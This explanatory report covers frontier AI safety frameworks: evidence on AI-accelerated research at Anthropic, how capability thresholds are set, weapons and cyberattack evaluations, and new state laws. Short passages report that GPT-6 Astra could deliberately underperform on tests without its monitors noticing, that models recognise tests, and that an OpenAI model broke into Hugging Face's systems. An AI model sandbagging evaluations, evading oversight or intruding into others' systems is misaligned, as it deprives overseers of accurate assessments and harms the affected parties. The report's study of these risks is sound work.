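Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes the version in force since July 2026, the company meets it when two things are true:

1. It observes or expects overall capabilities to advance twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to AI research.
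2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating that research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

Anthropic's early evidence on automated research was thin. In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little danger of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. In a review that May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but judged the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked that AI could greatly accelerate research long before automating all of it.

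In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa reports that a private version was less definite. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but it also called a speedup above two times "plausible". METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its review of the August report, METR considered it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

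By November Anthropic had gone further, telling potential investors in its share offering document that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but had not taken part in the assessment or seen the redacted evidence, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

That reading is reasonable but not certain, because METR's estimate doesn't quite measure what the policy describes. METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with its average over 19 months, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained pace. If that average includes an unusually slow stretch, which METR considers possible, the policy's ratio would be below two. METR's figures also cover well-specified tasks, while the policy covers capabilities overall. But the policy also counts what Anthropic expects, so if Anthropic measured 1.9 and saw no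 obstacle ahead, it would have trouble arguing that it doesn't expect to reach two.

### How much faster must the researchers be?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more than that. Cotra estimates how much in three steps.

1. *From overall progress to algorithms.* A model's ability depends on training compute and on algorithms that make better use of it. Suppose a capability index used to gain 14 points a year, seven from each. To gain 28 points while compute still supplies seven, algorithms must supply 21, or three times as many as before. They need to improve less than three times as fast if they supplied more than half of the original gain. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
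2. *From algorithms to labour.* Researchers find better algorithms by having ideas and testing them, and the tests need compute. If labour and experiments matter equally, a standard economic formula called Cobb–Douglas gives A = √(L × C). A is the speed of algorithmic progress, L is research labour and C is compute for experiments, each relative to its level without help from AI. With C fixed at 1, doubling A takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times.
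3. *From the start of the speed-up to today.* Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI must keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra puts the necessary increase at perhaps ten times.

Ten times the labour here means that every researcher thinks, types and reads ten times as fast. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would have to coordinate and would duplicate some of one another's work. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes a fourfold gain as one where Anthropic would be equally happy to keep AI or to give it up and have each technical employee do four hours of work in every hour. In April, Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was providing even that much.

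Squaring makes the result very sensitive to METR's estimate. In the example with equal contributions from compute and algorithms, a 1.3-fold pace requires about 2.6 times the labour, while a threefold pace requires 25 times. Counting only the 1.7-fold pace that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI gives about six times the labour. None of these figures includes Cotra's last step.

Cotra notes that a tenfold speedup is close to what Anthropic's employees report. In informal emoji polls on the company's messaging system, their average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. People may answer by thinking of the tasks AI helps with most and forget the time they spend waiting for training runs.

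### Can faster coding only help so much?

Cotra's formula assumes that more labour can always make up for a shortage of experiments, while a bottleneck model assumes that it can't. For example, a researcher might spend half the week coding and the other half choosing experiments, waiting for them and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, a week's work takes 0.5/10 + 0.5 = 0.55 weeks, so the researcher gets 1.8 times as much done. Even if the coding took no time, the researcher would get only twice as much done.

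The same reasoning applies to a whole company whose experiments take a fixed amount of compute. A more general formula covers both kinds of model:

A = (½Lʳ + ½Cʳ)^(1/r)

The number r describes how easily labour and compute can replace each other. As r approaches zero, the formula turns into Cotra's. The more negative r is, the tighter the bottleneck. With C again fixed at 1, algorithmic progress speeds up as follows:

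| Increase in research labour | No ceiling (r near 0) | Ceiling of 5.7 (r = −0.4) | Ceiling of 2 (r = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 4 times | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 9 times | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 10.0 | 3.9 | 2.0 |

The three versions are almost impossible to tell apart when AI doubles research labour, but when AI increases it a hundredfold, one version predicts five times as much acceleration as another. Early data on the speed-up are therefore little help in estimating how far it can go.

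Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the assessment counts against the most extreme bottleneck view. The pace of progress at Anthropic roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, and METR thinks AI was the main cause. If so, algorithmic progress must have sped up at least twofold. The last column never quite reaches that speedup, but the middle column does, with five to 22 times the labour instead of Cotra's four to nine. Davidson considers moderate ceilings like the middle column's plausible, so he changes his view of compute bottlenecks only slightly. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific ones.

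Data on how much code people write lead to a similar dispute. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by the second quarter of 2026 the company's engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code per day as before, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In a July analysis, METR (2026) assumed that coding had taken up half of researchers' time and that the new code was as useful as the old. The equal-weights formula then gives √8, or about 2.8 times as much research per person, even if AI helps with nothing else.

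Under the strict bottleneck model, eight times as much code could at most double a researcher's output, and much of the extra code would be of little use. The last part is plausible, because AI often writes longer programs than a person would for the same job, and people use it to add minor features they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. The figure of 2.8 is therefore better read as an estimate of the code's potential value than of Anthropic's actual gain.

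### Could something else explain the speed-up?

The most likely alternative explanation is nostalgebraist's proposal that large-scale reinforcement learning gave each company a single boost, and that Anthropic's came later than OpenAI's. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's boost, and Anthropic's similar boost may well have a similar cause. This also fits METR's lower estimate for all developers, because the rest of the industry would already have had its boost.

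METR partly agrees, since it accepts that factors other than AI may have played a large role in late 2025. It disagrees about why Anthropic's progress was still fast in October 2026, but its reasons for crediting AI are redacted. The explanations do lead to different predictions. A boost from reinforcement learning should either fade or leave progress at a new steady rate, while a strong feedback loop should make progress faster with each generation of models.

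Davidson points out that a feedback loop is still possible even if AI has contributed little to the recent speed-up. In such a loop, better models supply more research labour, which increases total research effort, which produces better models. If progress doubled without much help from AI, and neither hiring nor compute for experiments sped up sharply, then each unit of research effort must have produced more progress than people had thought. AI would therefore have a larger effect once it supplied much of the labour.

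In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, although AI was writing most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

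But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. The situation may have changed since October, or he may have meant that AI contributed a lot to progress without making it much faster. He gave no measurement to compare with October's, so the report is the stronger evidence.

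Google's data also show that the share of work AI does is a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI. That would help track automation, but a company could report a high share and still have its research slowed by waiting for experiments to finish.

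### What trials with people have found

A randomised trial can separate the effect of AI from those of hiring, compute and new training methods, at least on small tasks. METR ran one between February and June 2025 with experienced open-source programmers. It randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task, and tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). The programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, which is another reason to discount the polls at Anthropic.

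That result is now out of date because the tools of early 2025 were far weaker. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) found that programmers who had also taken part in the first trial needed 18% less time with AI, while newcomers needed 4% less. Neither result was statistically significant, since both confidence intervals ranged from a large time saving to a 9% increase in time.

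The people and tasks that would have benefited most from AI were the most likely to be missing from the second trial. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and the time spent on a task was hard to record when people worked on something else while an agent ran. METR concluded that the true benefit was probably larger than its estimates.

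METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the worst of these problems. Participants each had up to eight hours of active work to speed up the same program, which fine-tunes a model. METR randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, so nobody had to work without AI. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

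The pilot compares two models released about four months apart, so it leaves out whatever Opus 4.6 already added to unaided work. Its result therefore can't be compared directly with the labour increases in Cotra's model, which are relative to having no AI. A 1.8-fold gain in four months would still be remarkable if it held across research in general. But AI does best at tasks like making a program run faster, because each attempt gets a clear score within minutes or hours. The pilot did not test how much Fable 5 helps with work that is harder to score, such as choosing a research direction.

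## What is a dangerous capability level, and who sets it?

AI companies have defined several levels of ability at which their models could be dangerous without safeguards. One example is Anthropic's threshold for AI-driven research. When a model reaches one of these levels, its developer should add protections before releasing it, and in some cases before training it further. The companies choose the levels, run most of the tests and decide what the results mean, although governments have begun to regulate how they do this.

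### How a company derives a level

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes the usual method for setting these levels. Google looks for the main ways in which a model could lead to severe harm, then works out the smallest set of abilities the model would need for each. In practice, this means finding the step that stops most people today. A model that helps only with the easy steps adds little risk, because people can already do those.

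Google studied more than ten of the most damaging computer attacks of the past 15 years, according to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). It divided each attack into seven phases, such as scouting the target and delivering the malicious program. Experts estimated what each phase had cost, and Google estimated how much of it AI could foreseeably automate.

Suppose an attack costs $1 million: $100,000 to scout the target, $600,000 to find a flaw unknown to the software's makers and write a program to exploit it, and $300,000 for everything else. A model that halves the cost of scouting saves the attacker $50,000, while one that does nine-tenths of the work on the flaw saves $540,000, so many more groups could afford the attack. The ability to watch for is therefore finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-protected systems. OpenAI describes its highest capability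 level for computer attacks in much the same way.

The company must also decide how much extra harm is too much. If the lower cost raises the number of attempts from two to five a year, and each has a 10% chance of causing $2 billion of damage, the expected damage rises from $400 million to $1 billion a year. Google's level depends on the increase, $600 million in this example, compared with a world without generative AI. A model reaches the level if it causes "additional expected harm at severe scale", but Google gives no figure for "severe".

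Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) applies similar reasoning to new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, where the main barrier is scarce expertise. A team with recent PhD graduates and millions of dollars would still have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, so the threshold is a model that could take the specialist's place. Anthropic measures how much a model helps against a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, because a new model could look harmless if it were compared with a previous one that gave nearly as much help.

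Some dangers have no history to analyse. Google set its levels for automated AI research by overall judgement, without trying to estimate the harm that could follow. It calls its level for harmful manipulation "exploratory" because research on the subject is at an early stage. Such levels are informed guesses about when to become more careful, and they are based on less evidence than the level for computer attacks.

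### The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

The table compares version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy (in force since July 2026), version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and version 3.1 of Google's framework (April 2026). OpenAI explained its two levels in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Areas | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | Chemical and biological weapons; computer attacks; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; computer attacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment |
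| Levels | Four separate thresholds: known weapons, new weapons, sabotage, automated research | High and Critical | Tracked and Critical |
| Wording | For known weapons: can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use them | High: could amplify existing routes to severe harm. Critical: could open unprecedented new ones | Tracked: could lead to significant but not severe harm. Critical: could lead to severe harm |
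| Promise | Keep safeguards against weapons at least as strong as now; report on risks every three to six months; delay development in certain competitive situations | High: no release until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. Critical: such safeguards during development too | No general release until an internal body accepts the remaining risk. Critical levels also need a written safety case |

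Companies use similar names for different capability levels. A model can reach Google's critical level for computer attacks by giving enough help with familiar kinds of attack, so that level is probably closer to OpenAI's High than to OpenAI's Critical. The companies also set thresholds for different areas. Anthropic has no separate threshold for computer attacks, and OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025, choosing to address it through usage rules for its products.

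Google added the tracked levels in April 2026. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that they trigger assessment and safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. One covers weapons that could cause significant but not severe harm. The other covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it when it knows enough about its surroundings, and is good enough at evading basic oversight, that Google can't rule out the model seriously undermining human control.

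Google also recommends how secure a model should be at each critical level, because anyone who steals a model's parameters can remove its safeguards. For weapons, computer attacks and manipulation, the security should stop insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. Google recommends its strongest protection for a model that could replace any Google team working on AI capabilities, because a thief with enough compute could use the model to build far more powerful ones.

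### One model's assessment

Google's test of Gemini 3 Pro for computer attacks, in November 2025, shows the procedure:

1. *Early warning tests.* Google gave the model problems at the level of an experienced security professional. It solved 11 of the 12 hard problems in an older set, but none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish.
2. *Alert threshold.* Google sets this slightly below the critical level, to warn that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Gemini 3 Pro crossed it, as Gemini 2.5 Pro had done before.
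3. *Fuller study.* Google used its analysis of past attacks to judge how much the model would lower an attacker's costs. It also considered the findings of outside groups, which had tested a similar earlier version with their own methods.
4. *Decision.* Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical level and approved it for release, but kept its safeguards against computer attacks as a precaution.

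The tests for weapons relied more on experts, who tried to get useful instructions from the model at each stage of an imagined attack and compared them with what they could find on the internet. Google also drew on early results from a laboratory trial with novices. That trial used Gemini 2.5 Pro because experiments with people take so long that a new model may replace the one being tested before they finish.

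### Why a low score tells more than a high one

Google describes the knowledge covered by its multiple-choice tests as necessary but not sufficient for causing harm. A model that can't answer basic questions about laboratory work is unlikely to guide a novice through it, but one that answers them all may still leave out crucial details or give advice the novice can't carry out.

Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and dangerous models pass a knowledge test 95% of the time while harmless ones pass half the time. Failing the test then lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 1%, while passing raises it only to about 17%.

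A low score is reassuring only if the test brought out the model's full ability. Attackers may put a lot of effort into getting more out of a model, so Google gives models tools and extra compute during tests. A model might also recognise a test and do badly on purpose. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on this possibility in its assessment of weapons risks.

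Once models pass the tests for a dangerous capability, a company can no longer use those tests to show that a model is safe. Google then says it "cannot rule out" that the model has reached the critical level, and applies safeguards as if it had. This is cautious, but a company may restrict a harmless model for months while it looks for better evidence.

On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's Critical level for computer attacks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Experts also had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating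 system. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level.

Computer attacks are unusual because testers can check directly whether an attack gives control of the machine. Nobody can run the equivalent test for a biological weapon, so a company has to infer the danger from written tests, harmless laboratory tasks and expert opinion. A "cannot rule out" verdict may therefore last much longer for biological weapons.

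### Can companies judge their own models?

A company that has spent heavily on a model has a motive to find it safe. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision. If their case relies heavily on the risks that rivals' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve it. The policy requires outside review only when a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public report omits information that readers need to judge the risk. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed that threshold. The trust can request a review at any time.

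Anthropic replies that it chooses reviewers with no financial stake in the company and lets them publish their criticism. It would also prefer third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are good enough. Reviewers do object, as METR did in May when it found the company's evidence on automated research inadequate. But neither METR nor Google's outside testers can stop a release.

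Vague wording makes self-assessment more of a problem. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that OpenAI commits itself to little because it doesn't make clear how sure it must be that its safeguards work. Astra's release is an example. Astra refused 91.5% of requests when OpenAI tried to trick it into helping with computer attacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI judged that this and other safeguards, such as monitoring, reduced the risk enough for release. But in its announcement, it didn't give a refusal rate below which it would have held the model back.

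Anthropic defends flexible wording on the grounds that precise rules go out of date. Its first policy set fixed tests and a sixfold safety margin between current models and the next threshold. It dropped the margin in 2024 because the science was too immature to justify an exact figure. The perfect score on ExploitBench supports the case for flexibility, since a limit based on that test would already be useless. However, a company can replace its tests and still announce, before each assessment, which results would make it stop.

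Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI's approach covers only specific, measurable threats, so a danger that nobody has described or knows how to measure triggers no response. OpenAI and Google partly accept this. OpenAI lists further abilities that it is studying but has not yet made into full categories, including a model's ability to copy itself or deliberately underperform, and Google says it keeps looking for new areas of risk.

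### How a promise to pause changed

Critics also complain that companies rewrite their policies as their models approach the limits those policies set. The clearest case is Anthropic, which rewrote its promise to stop if its safeguards fell behind.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that in the first version of the policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Version 2.0, from October 2024, kept that commitment but replaced fixed tests with a general argument that a model was far enough from the thresholds. The May version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. However, it narrowed the security requirement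 so that safeguards no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders.

In February 2026, Version 3.0 removed the unconditional promise. Anthropic now commits to delaying development in two main situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model past its automated-research threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show they have contained the risk, and Anthropic's own protections fall short of theirs. In April it added that it might also pause in other circumstances. It has since reworded its thresholds for new weapons and automated research.

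Anthropic's reason is that if one company pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. This argument is serious because the danger to the public depends on every developer. But Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen, so it gave up the promise before it had to. The new conditions also leave out the most important case in a race, where several companies are close together and one is careless. Anthropic (2026) said the rewrite was also meant to make its decisions more transparent, and the regular risk reports give outsiders more to criticise than before.

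OpenAI has also tied its rules to what its rivals release. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk. After its April 2025 update, it would consider releasing a high-risk model with suitable safeguards, and even a critical-risk one if a competitor had already released something similar. Google also considers rivals' models when it judges how much risk a release would add. This makes sense for a single release, because withholding a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is already available. But it means that one company's mistake can loosen the limits for the whole industry.

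A change of method can have a similar effect. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think crossed Google's alert threshold for weapons in 2025, and Google at first couldn't rule out that it had reached the critical level. Google then revised its framework, and the later Gemini 3 Pro did not cross the alert threshold under the new rules. Google says these rules reflect real-world harm more accurately. That may be true, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the rules are more accurate or just more convenient for Google.

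Some of the changes have strengthened the rules. Google's tracked levels start precautions earlier, and its latest version raised the recommended security for several critical levels. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August, after its assessment of Astra and after another of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and extended its monitoring. The monitoring added roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covered. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. The break-in was part of the reason for these delays, so they are only partial evidence that capability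 levels can slow a company down.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), the California law also protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

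A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. The audits should make it harder for a company to ignore its own framework, but the state laws mostly leave companies to define dangerous capability levels themselves.

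The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, and companies that sign its Code of Practice agree to write a framework for doing so. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026) reports that the European Commission can now evaluate models itself, restrict their sale, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

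OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May to show how it meets the Californian and European rules. This framework covers harmful manipulation, although OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework a year earlier.

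## How much can models help with weapons and computer attacks?

AI companies rate their own models higher for computer attacks than for weapons. OpenAI places its leading models at its highest level for computer attacks. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI and Anthropic each place their models at the lower of two levels.

### What companies have reported

Most of these judgements appear in system cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models. The table lists some from 2025 and 2026. "Known" and "new" refer to Anthropic's two thresholds for weapons. A dash means that no level is listed, not that the model is harmless.

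| Date | Model | Biological and chemical weapons | Computer attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (Google) | Google could not at first rule out its critical level | – |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | Below the alert threshold | Above the alert threshold, below the critical level |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (OpenAI) | – | Below High |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Known: yes. New: no | No threshold |
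| By August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | – | High |
| 1 September 2026 | Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | Known: yes. New: no | No threshold |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | – | Critical |
| 22 September 2026 | Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Known: yes. New: no | No threshold |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (OpenAI) | High | Critical |

OpenAI's ratings of its models' ability to help with computer attacks rose from below High to Critical in less than ten months. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* introduced a frontier coding model in November 2025 that OpenAI did not treat as High. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High the following February, and it still rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to be rated Critical.

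The weapons column changes less, but each level covers a wide range of ability, and Anthropic has become less sure of its assessments. In June it concluded that Mythos 5 could not help enough with new weapons to reach the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 expresses "some uncertainty" about the same conclusion. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 said that the model still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold, and that these limited its ability to substitute for scarce experts.

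OpenAI's rating for biology is also open to some doubt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on the tests for the High level and slightly better on those for Critical. Mowshowitz doubts that the model has reached Critical but isn't confident of this. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when researchers told GPT-6 Astra to do badly on tests, it could do so without OpenAI's monitors detecting it. This makes a low score on the biology tests less reassuring, though it doesn't show that either model held back on them.

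### Written tests of biology

The best-known written test is the 2025 Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems in laboratory work with viruses. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the expert virologists who took it, even though the experts answered questions in their own specialties.

Models have since moved much further ahead. SecureBio, an organisation that assesses biological risks, tested OpenAI's latest model before its release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the model a score of about 61%, compared with 21.6% for experts. The model did equally well on an updated version of the test that is harder to pass using shortcuts.

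The latest gains are small and uneven, and SecureBio found no distinct jump in ability. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on both versions of the virology test, and slightly higher on a test about human pathogens. But it did worse on molecular biology and on a set of highly specialised questions.

These scores measure more knowledge than an ordinary user can get from the model, because SecureBio tested a version without the separate programs that block dangerous requests and did not count any questions the model refused to answer.

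AI also helps people with little training do better on written tasks. In an online trial with several models and eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, none involving lab work, novices with a language model were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the task sets also had scores from experts who used only the internet, and the novices with AI beat them on three.

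### Laboratory trials with novices

Trials in a real laboratory are slow and expensive, so there have been few. One early pilot involved ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done this kind of work. Some had only the internet, while the others could also use OpenAI's o1. Those with o1 did somewhat better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and a trial with ten people could have detected only a very large effect.

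Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran the largest trial. In it, 153 people, mostly undergraduates, worked on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

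The AI group could use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the programs that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models but none in the laboratory techniques. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each came from.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks. The table also shows results for one of those tasks, growing cells. Its estimate for a typical task combines data from all five tasks.

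| Measure | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Grew cells, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |
| Estimate for a typical task | – | – | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) |

The first row tells us little because only four people finished in one group and five in the other. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have been ahead, at 7.8%. The interval ranges from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to more than doubling it.

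Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. In a survey, experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. The tasks were much harder than expected, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The other results suggest that AI gave modest help. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed the step, and the AI group grew cells successfully about six days sooner. For a typical task, the improvement was probably no more than about 2.6 times. However, Hong and colleagues chose the analysis behind that estimate after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis.

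The trial also didn't cover everything an attacker would have to do. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of carrying out one project from start to finish. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. It is an even weaker guide to the models of late 2026, because participants did most of their work with models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, since GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Nobody seems to have published a trial of this size with models from 2026.

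### Why do tests and trials disagree?

Laboratory trials measure how well a person performs with a model's help, which written tests of the model alone do not. Experts write the test questions, so each question already contains the right technical terms and the relevant details. A novice whose experiment has failed may not know which details to mention or whether the model's answer makes sense.

Suppose that a novice describes a problem properly half the time, a model gives the right advice on 60% of properly described problems, and the novice can carry out good advice 60% of the time. The novice then solves 18% of problems this way (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6). A better model that gave the right advice on 90% of properly described problems would raise that share to only 27%.

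Some evidence suggests that people fail to get the most out of models. In the online trial, models working alone often did better than novices who used them. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture, even though several tasks involved judging things by eye. But the people who used AI most were no more successful at growing cells than the rest, so simply using it more would probably not have helped.

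Another explanation is tacit knowledge, which is skill people learn by doing or watching and find hard to put into words. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show how to do things. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less confident that it was helping, while people without it became more confident that it would have helped.

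*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that relying on this barrier is risky and that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this view. Researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult without a teacher, yet more than half of the people with only the internet managed it. However, very few people completed all the core tasks, so some barrier clearly remained.

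Part of that barrier was bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a study for SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks. One of the core tasks began with a planning step that required only a computer, so poor manual skill couldn't explain a failure there. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 people who reached this step as having chosen the right materials. But many had asked for several options, only some of which were right, and the notebooks showed that only 29 people ended up with a workable plan.

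Twelve people completed the task, which is 21% of 56 but 41% of 29, so the practical work may have been less of an obstacle than it first seemed. The 41% may be too high for novices in general, because people who planned well may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the earlier mistakes and handled badly written questions better. A new trial could therefore find a larger benefit, although better answers from the models don't guarantee one.

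If the main problem was bad advice, better models will help novices more, and written tests are a useful early warning. If it was lack of skill, test scores could keep rising with little effect in the laboratory. UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* announces a project to measure how closely test scores track real laboratory ability.

People with biological training may be more important to watch than novices, because they can ask better questions and spot wrong answers. In written tests by Anthropic, biologists with PhDs who used AI scored well above a comparison group, though even their best plans had flaws. The most relevant evidence about trained attackers would come from laboratory trials with people like these, but there seem to have been none.

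### What models can do in computer attacks

Tests of computer attacks are more realistic because they can target software that people use every day. On OpenAI's test of 20 recently disclosed flaws in one widely used program, GPT-6 Astra produced working attacks much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, while writing far less text. During the test, it also found and used two previously unreported flaws, which OpenAI then began disclosing to the program's maintainers.

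When experts had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system, it again found unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks. These results relate mainly to the part of OpenAI's definition of Critical that concerns unknown flaws. A model can also qualify as Critical by devising and carrying out a new strategy for a whole attack, given only a goal. The tests used a version of Astra with fewer restrictions than the one most customers get.

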